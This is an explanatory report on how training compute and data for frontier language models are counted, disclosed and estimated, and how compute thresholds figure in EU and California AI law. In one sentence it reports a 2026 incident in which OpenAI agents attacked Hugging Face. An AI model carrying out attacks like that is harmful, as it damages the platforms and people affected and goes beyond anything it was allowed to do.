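# Training data and compute in frontier language models, and whether scale explains their analytical ability

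## What training compute, training data and analytical ability mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It consists of a long series of multiplications and additions whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The most capable models at any moment are called frontier models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them on trillions of words and word fragments, using 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, and mostly keep the exact figures secret. Since 2020, the amounts of data and computation have grown many times over, and the models have gone from making mistakes in simple arithmetic to solving open problems in mathematics. How much of this improvement the growth in data and computation explains depends partly on how one defines computation and ability.

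### How developers make a language model

Training data starts as web pages, books, code and scientific papers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. The dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. The ratio varies with the tokenizer's vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which published their data and code as well as their parameters. The smallest model has a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens and the others 250,624, and the smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens. Token counts from different developers are therefore only roughly comparable.

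In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token in a text, trillions of times over. Each time, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training program adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, went through 15.1 trillion tokens this way, many of them from synthetic text, which other models had generated. Developers often follow with "mid-training", the same exercise on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text (another 1.9 trillion tokens for this model) with longer documents and more worked reasoning. This report counts mid-training as part of pretraining because the exercise is the same, and uses "base model" to mean the model at the end of it.

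Post-training is all the further training that turns a base model, which continues text, into one that answers questions well. It includes imitation of good demonstrations and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking program or another model scores the result, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For the 375-billion-parameter model, the K2 team trained separate specialist models in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged their parameters into one model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek also trained specialists, but combined them by distillation, in which a single model learned to reproduce their outputs (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, learn to do this mostly in post-training.

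Where developers have published the details, pretraining takes most of the training effort. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining for its 32-billion-parameter model and about 9 days of post-training. Days are only a rough measure of the number of operations, because the number of chips in use varied, but *K2-Horizon* also attributes most of the compute to pretraining.

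The parameters stay fixed after training, and generating each answer takes inference compute. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates this at about 2 operations per parameter in use for each token. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a 200-token answer therefore uses about fifty times as much compute as a model of the same size that answers straight away. Test scores depend on this compute as well as on training compute. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller of two models did about as well as the larger on reasoning tests when it was allowed more tokens for thinking, although it stayed behind on tests of knowledge.

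### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) used to train a model. Two numbers are enough to estimate it.

For each token, the network multiplies an incoming number by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, so the forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token.

The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, costs about twice as much. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, have set out the operations one by one. At each layer of the network the program has to calculate how the error would respond to a change in the layer's parameters. It also has to calculate how the error would respond to a change in the layer's input, so that the correction can travel on to the layer before. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication as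 large as the one in the forward pass, which makes 4 operations per parameter per token. With the forward pass the total is 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues used this rule in 2020, and it has become the standard approximation. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, it gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

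The rule leaves out the work of updating the parameters, which takes a few operations per parameter. This happens only once per batch of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, so it adds a negligible amount of compute per token. The rule also leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. This is a bigger omission because the compute attention needs per token grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention adds about 13% to the rule's estimate for the largest K2-Horizon model at 8,192 tokens, the length used for most of its training. At the 512,000-token lengths of its last mid-training stages, attention would take roughly eight times as much compute as everything the rule counts. Those stages use a small part of the data, so the estimate for the whole training run is still fairly close, but the rule would greatly underestimate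 the compute for any training dominated by very long texts. It also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model must generate attempts before it can learn from them, and the developer may discard many of them.

The total also depends on which computation is counted. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models above a compute threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify what counts for such models. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discarded. It excludes failed experiments and the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller one learned from. A distilled model can therefore have a low total when much of the computation behind its ability is counted in another model's total. A figure for training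 compute should come with a note on whether it includes post-training.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The rule assumes that every parameter is used for every token, which is true of "dense" models. Many recent frontier models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, as defined in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026). Each layer of a dense model contains a large block of parameters called the feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router. For each token, the router scores every expert, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. In most layers of the largest K2-Horizon model, the router picks 8 experts out of 192, and one further expert handles every token.

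Experts that the router doesn't select for a token do no arithmetic for it, so the rule should count only active parameters, those used for any one token. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes 6 operations per active parameter as the widely adopted approximation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the rule gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. With total parameters, it would give 3.2 × 10^26, which is more than thirty times too high.

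A mixture-of-experts model can store more than its active parameter count suggests, because different tokens go to different experts. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally, but the mixture-of-experts model used less than a seventh of the compute. *K2-Horizon* found a similar result at a larger size, with a model of under 5 billion active parameters nearly matching a dense model of 32 billion. Tian and colleagues conclude that neither the total nor the active parameter count is a reliable guide to performance by itself. Raw FLOP is also unreliable by itself for comparing a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model.

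### Loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, usually text held back from training. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token when predicting what came next, and the loss on the whole text is the average over all its tokens.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct next token at four successive positions. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.15. Half of the total penalty comes from the token with a probability of 0.1. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is about 3.2 here. The model therefore did as well as an even guess among roughly three tokens. In a 2026 post, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, prefers the term log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as loss.

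A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing which text and tokenizer were used. Computer code is more predictable than poetry, and a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to guess. Some developers therefore divide the total penalty by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. If the four tokens above filled 16 bytes of storage, the total penalty of 4.61 would convert to 6.64 bits, or 0.42 bits per byte. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares three base models in bits per byte.

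Researchers like loss because it falls smoothly as models grow, along curves that Kaplan and colleagues fitted with simple formulas. Pachocki concedes that it has two weaknesses as a measure of ability. First, text is partly unpredictable, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, and nobody knows its value. Second, a model can do much more when it writes out a chain of reasoning, but this does not lower its loss at all.

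### Analytical ability and how tests score it

Analytical ability here means success on multi-step problems that require reasoning as well as recall. The tests used to measure it determine what the term covers, so it helps to know which skills they require.

| Task | Example | What the model submits | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | AIME, a US school competition | A whole number | Match with the answer key |
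| Research mathematics | FrontierMath; open problems | A checkable answer, or a proof | A program checks the answer; mathematicians or proof-checking software check the proof |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | One of four options | Share correct; pure guessing earns 25% |
| Data analysis | Questions about a supplied data file | A figure or a written finding | Comparison with a reference answer, or a marking scheme |
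| Forecasting | Events that have not happened yet | A probability | Squared distance from the outcome (1 or 0), so 80% on an event that happens costs 0.04 |
| Long programming tasks | SWE-bench Verified | A change to existing software | Whether the software then passes its tests |

The boundary between analytical ability and plain knowledge is not sharp. Ettinger and colleagues list GPQA under knowledge, and one could argue that answering its graduate science questions mostly requires having read the right things. For programming and similar work, the evaluation group METR also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given rate of success.

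Each of these tests is useful for only a limited time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 led with 43.9% when MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, came out in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there was almost no room left to improve. Researchers call a test saturated when strong models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Epoch AI finds that tests tend to saturate within one to three years, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that METR's time-horizon tasks were saturating by early 2026. A test that is still too hard is also little use for comparing models, because nearly all of them score zero.

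The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this by merging many tests into one scale (41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability number, and each test gets a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the expected score rises as capability increases. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two tests have a difficulty of 145.4, and a model at 150 should score 72% on the steeper one and 59% on the shallower. The program finds the numbers that best fit all known scores at once, so two models can share a scale without having taken the same tests. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5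 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses neither compute nor release date, which matters when comparing the index with compute. The drawback is that one number has to represent everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than the common scale predicted, and worse on a test involving images.

### Predicting, causing and accounting for ability

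Arguments about scale often run together three questions that need different evidence.

Scale predicts ability if knowing a model's training compute helps in guessing its test scores. A correlation across released models is enough for that, whatever its cause.

Testing whether scale causes ability requires an experiment that increases compute while keeping the data, design and post-training the same, and measures whether scores rise. *K2-Horizon* comes close, with four models of different sizes trained on the same 22 trillion tokens using the same recipe. However, only the base models are directly comparable, because the team adapted post-training to each size.

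Compute could be a powerful cause of analytical ability and still account for little of a recent improvement, if some other change caused most of it. Similarly, fertiliser raises crop yields, but it cannot explain a better harvest in a year when the farmer used the same amount as before.

Scaling up always comes with other changes, because developers keep revising their methods. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for two of their institute's models, Olmo 3 and its predecessor, both with 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME, up from its predecessor's 4.6%. It had different training data, examples of written-out reasoning in its mid-training and more extensive reinforcement learning, and it reasons at length before it answers. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, it did slightly worse than its predecessor. The same table includes Alibaba's Qwen 3, which also has 32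 billion parameters but was trained on about six times as many tokens as Olmo 3. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, that means about six times the pretraining compute. Qwen 3 scored 80.8% on the AIME, almost the same as Olmo 3, but led by ten points on GPQA. These two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive, but it suggests that how much scale matters may vary from one kind of task to another.

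Better data can also make up for a smaller model. The base model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* has at most 16 billion active parameters but performs about as well as the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better selection of training text.

Across the industry, these changes tend to happen at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and the pace changed in April 2024. That was roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading developers began to focus more on reinforcement learning. Training runs were growing throughout, so a chart of compute against ability would show both rising, but not how much of the improvement came from compute.

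## What developers have disclosed about data and compute

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually publish enough to calculate the total compute used to train them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish far less about their best models, and part of what outsiders know comes from leaks, court records and brief company statements.

### Open-weight models

The best sources are the technical reports that developers publish with their models. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all give parameter counts and the number of training tokens. Anyone who downloads a model can check its parameter count, but outsiders can't check the token count unless the developer also releases the training data.

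| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 (stated by Meta) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 (by the rule) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 (by the rule) |
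| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 (by the rule) |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | about 1 × 10^24 (by the rule) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 (by the rule) |

"By the rule" means 6 × active parameters × training tokens. None of the totals includes post-training. Llama 3.1 used far more compute than the rest because it is a large dense model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released about two years later, has four times as many total parameters but took about a quarter of the compute to pretrain.

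DeepSeek did not give a FLOP total for V3, but it reported that pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour). Meta reported 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, on chips with about the same arithmetic speed. That is 11.6 times as many, and the FLOP totals in the table differ by almost exactly the same factor, so the two companies' figures are consistent. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's whole training run at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Many news reports took this for the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

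Developers publish figures for post-training less often. DeepSeek reported 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training for V3, or 0.2% of the model's total. It later reported about 147,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model it built from V3, which is roughly 5% of V3's total.

Developers disclose more about how much data they use than about what it contains. Meta describes Llama 3's mix as roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English, but does not list the sources. Alibaba says it trained Qwen3 on about 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning. For Kimi K2, Moonshot had a model rewrite some of its best text in different styles, so some of the 15.5 trillion training tokens are rewrites rather than separate human writing. Ettinger and colleagues released the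 Olmo 3 data, and the K2 team released the data for K2-Horizon. These are two of the few cases where outsiders can count the tokens and examine the text.

### GPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI used to publish the same kind of detail. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens using 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. It also lists each dataset's share of the training mix: 60% filtered web pages, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, and most of the rest books and Wikipedia. Google was equally open about PaLM in 2022, reporting 540 billion parameters, 780 billion tokens and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

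In 2023, OpenAI and Google stopped disclosing the sizes of their largest models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* omits the model's size, hardware, training compute and how the company built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Its charts plot performance against compute, but they set GPT-4's compute to 1, so they show the compute of smaller models only relative to GPT-4's. Google withheld the size of PaLM 2 in May, and its first Gemini report, in December, gave parameter counts only for the two smallest models, which were meant for phones. Anthropic's documents for Claude list broad types of data, such as public web pages, licensed material, data from users who had agreed to its use and text that Anthropic generated itself, but not the amount of each.

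Leaks fill some of the gaps. CNBC reported in May 2023, from internal documents, that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, some 280 billion of them active, and was trained on 13 trillion tokens using 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI has never confirmed these figures. They are consistent with each other, since applying the usual rule to the active parameters and tokens gives almost exactly the reported compute, but this doesn't verify them because the compute figure could have been calculated the same way.

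Lawsuits have revealed a little about training data. In June 2025, in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Such findings are more reliable than a leak because both sides could challenge the evidence. But they cover only the issues in the case, and this ruling did not establish how many tokens any Claude model was trained on.

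Executives sometimes give a partial figure to support an argument. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, as part of an argument that DeepSeek's costs were less surprising than they seemed. A month later Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 FLOP model, and Anthropic told him that it should not count as one.

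### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

Anthropic made a similar disclosure about most of its 2026 models on December 4, 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the company's record of pretraining loss, published in reply to a similar release by OpenAI. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. In a short passage on compute, he wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), also quotes him as writing that "[i]n many cases they used considerably less." Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and argues that training compute is no longer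 a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expanded on this the same day in posts on X, summarised in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models take. He thinks frontier progress tracks compute less closely than people expected, and that much of the recent gain has come from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much, though he still considers compute a foundation of AI development. In a follow-up reported by backslashN, he clarified that the figure includes post-training.

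The statement gives an upper limit for most of the models, but it doesn't give a figure for any individual model or name the exceptions. Anthropic releases small models alongside large ones, so small models could make up much of that majority. But McCandlish says the group includes "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", so not every important model is an exception. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the wording leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models to have used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He expects that some earlier Opus models used less, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8. He bases these guesses partly on prices and hardware.

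Another gap in disclosure is the number format. Computers can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. A model with a given number of active parameters and training tokens needs the same number of operations in either format, but chips usually do 8-bit operations about twice as fast, and by Nesov's figures Nvidia's newer Rubin chips do them 4.4 times as fast. A training run of 10^26 FLOP could therefore require quite different amounts of hardware and money, depending on the format. Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit format. After the announcement, he thought it more likely that the company had used 16-bit numbers and about half as many chips as he had assumed.

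It is also unclear whether the totals include compute used for the larger models from which smaller ones were distilled, or for reinforcement learning attempts that the company discarded.

Anthropic has some incentive to make the claim, because it makes the company look more efficient than its rivals and supports a change in the law that it has asked for. But the disclosure also gives competitors useful information, and the change would bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation. The claim is also modest, since a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is still more than ten times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

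### Why developers keep the figures secret

Developers mostly cite competition as their reason for withholding details. Pachocki (2026) writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing OpenAI's loss figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. McCandlish likewise accepted that Anthropic's statement would hurt the company competitively.

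A rival that knows a model's active parameter count and price can estimate the developer's profit margin fairly well, because the parameter count largely determines how much computation each answer takes. It can also compare training compute with test scores to judge how efficient the developer's methods are. If the rival has used three times as much compute on a model that does no better, it learns that a more efficient method exists and is worth looking for, even if it doesn't know what that method is.

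Developers probably also keep their data sources secret because a list would help copyright holders work out whether they have a claim, though companies seldom give this reason. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' case described above, and other developers face similar suits.

The safety argument in the GPT-4 report was that details of how to build a powerful model could help people who would build one carelessly. This is a better reason for withholding methods than for withholding the total compute used in training. Knowing that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP would help someone draw up a budget, but not train the model.

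### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and has extra duties to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents. The provider may argue that its model should not have the label. The Commission can also apply the label to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

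Very little of this reaches the public. The provider must record training compute and other technical details in documentation that the Commission's AI Office can ask to see, but officials have to keep trade secrets confidential. The provider must publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the Commission. The summary lists the main data sources and the web domains from which the provider collected the most text. For the amount of text, the provider only has to tick a range, and the highest is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Every model in the table above except Olmo 3 falls in that range, so the summary would not show the difference between Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens and Qwen3's 36 trillion.

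Among the open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B is nearly four times over the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining compute is about 97% of the threshold by the usual rule for estimating it. Attention, post-training and private synthetic data would add to that figure and could easily put the model over the threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Every model in the table is well below the threshold. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". The heaviest duties apply to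 "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review.

These large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, along with a transparency report for each release. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they handle risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law does not require them to publish training compute or dataset size. They also report serious safety incidents and risk assessments for internally used models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the Legislature exempted these reports from public records requests. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a summary of their training data but lets them give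 the data's size as a general range.

The figure in Anthropic's statement includes post-training, as the California count does, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not be frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. But some duties apply only to particular frontier models, and a more efficient training method could exempt a very capable model from them.

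Other states have followed California. According to *United States*, Jonathan Tam's survey of these laws, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

The main argument for a compute threshold is practical. Developers can estimate the total from the planned size of the model and dataset before training starts, when the model's abilities cannot yet be tested. Inspectors can compare the total with chip purchases and electricity use. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts most companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to identify models that warrant notification and closer examination. Tests and risk assessments can then inform which safeguards a model needs. The paper also advises regulators to update the threshold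 and combine it with other measures.

Better methods keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, which makes a fixed compute threshold a less reliable filter over time. Barnett (2025) cites an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, at which the same change would take about four and a half years. At either rate, the threshold eventually misses models as capable as those it was written to cover, while still covering older and less efficient ones.

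The kind of training matters too. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the reasoning training for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, probably used less than 10% as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4o, but brought a large improvement in reasoning. A law that adds all training FLOP together treats both kinds of training as equal. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that lawmakers in several countries assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models just as companies were turning to inference-time reasoning. The compute a model uses while answering does not count towards a training threshold.

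Anthropic wants to keep the compute threshold but lower it. When it supported SB 53, the company called 10^26 a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone could miss capable models. His example was the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the threshold had left that incident outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes its training is more efficient, though he acknowledged that he cannot see their figures. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

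David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too low. In October 2026 he wrote that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which used this threshold, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he argued that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic's statement four days later undercuts that comparison, at least for Claude. If some of the models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold well above that would have missed them.

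Sacks's point about cost is harder to dismiss. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency and its assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 10^25 FLOP of pretraining would cost about $16 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Compute will also get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10^26. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far would cover only about 14 to 16 models a year. But that threshold would rise whenever someone completed a larger run, which is the wrong direction if capable models are getting cheaper to train.

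A revenue test would address much of the start-up problem. McCandlish described the recommendation as one for large developers. If the law defined "large" as SB 53 does, a company with under $500 million in revenue would be exempt from the heaviest duties, however much compute it used. The drawback is that a small company with a dangerous model would also be exempt.

The figure also matters for proposed international agreements, which would have inspectors monitor large computing clusters. backslashN takes Anthropic's statement as bad news for these plans, because a smaller run is easier to hide. Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, an equally strong model would still take 10^26 FLOP, which is a large run. Barnett adds that researchers need compute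 for the experiments that lead to better methods, so limits on compute would probably slow the progress that makes those limits less effective.

California may change its threshold soon. Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025) notes that the state's Department of Technology must make recommendations on updating the law by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. In November 2026, a panel that Governor Gavin Newsom convened recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that the plan would let the state cap this amount. Such a rule would cover research compute that is not counted as part of any single model's training. The legislature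 returns on December 7 and has not yet voted on any of the panel's recommendations.

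## How outsiders estimate undisclosed training runs

Most of the published compute figures for GPT, Claude and Gemini models are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The mid-2025 version had 33 entries, and Epoch rated only nine of its estimates "high-precision", none of them for a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Analysts estimate compute for these three model families from indirect evidence, such as leaked chip counts, remarks about cost, test scores, prices, or the total number of chips the company had at the time.

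### Parameters and tokens, or chips and hours

The most accurate estimate comes from the usual rule, 6 × active parameters × training tokens. If both inputs are right, the main error is the omission of attention, which added about 13% for the largest K2-Horizon model. Developers of closed models publish neither input, so analysts often start from the hardware instead:

training compute ≈ number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed × utilisation

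Peak speed is the manufacturer's advertised maximum, in operations per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that training achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips sometimes wait for data from memory or from each other, and large runs stop and restart when hardware fails.

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 for outsiders to estimate its training compute by both methods. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip for the Chinese market. The H800 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations. The estimated 3.3 × 10^24 is about 35% of that,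 which is the implied utilisation. Including the operations used for attention, which the rule omits, would raise this to nearly 40%.

Estimates of utilisation for other large runs are similar. Meta's 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B also imply about 35%. For GPT-4, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by SemiAnalysis, that put the run at around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Combined with the leaked total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, this gives about 34%. The GPT-4 figure is weaker evidence than the other two because whoever calculated the leaked total may have assumed a utilisation to get it.

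An analyst who knows the chips and the hours can therefore assume something like 40% and expect a fairly good answer, but only after choosing the right peak speed. The H800 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in 8-bit. Measured against the 8-bit peak, V3's utilisation was only about 17%. Here is what the wrong assumption does to the estimate, along with the mistake of using total instead of active parameters:

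| Inputs for DeepSeek-V3 | Estimate (FLOP) | Relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| 671 billion total parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 | 18 |
| 2.66 million chip-hours at 40% of 16-bit peak | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 |
| 2.66 million chip-hours at 40% of 8-bit peak | 7.6 × 10^24 | 2.3 |

The number format matters only when someone works back from hardware, so it does not affect the first two rows.

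Outsiders can also estimate chip-hours from a model's training compute. By the usual rule, pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If its training got as much useful work out of each chip-hour as DeepSeek-V3's did, it would have taken about 7.9 million chip-hours on the same chips. Newer chips would need fewer hours.

When a developer mentions only a cost, analysts divide it by a rental price to get chip-hours. Epoch AI did this for Mistral's first Large model. Anthropic said, in a note that Willison (2025) quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 per hour and 35% of an H100's 16-bit peak, a dollar buys about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, so a budget of $20 million to $90 million would buy between 1.2 × 10^25 and 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's range is wider, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25.

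The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate from hardware. The chips spend much of their time generating attempts, and the speed of generation depends more on how fast they read memory than on how fast they calculate. Assuming 40% utilisation for those hours would probably overstate the number of operations.

### Test scores

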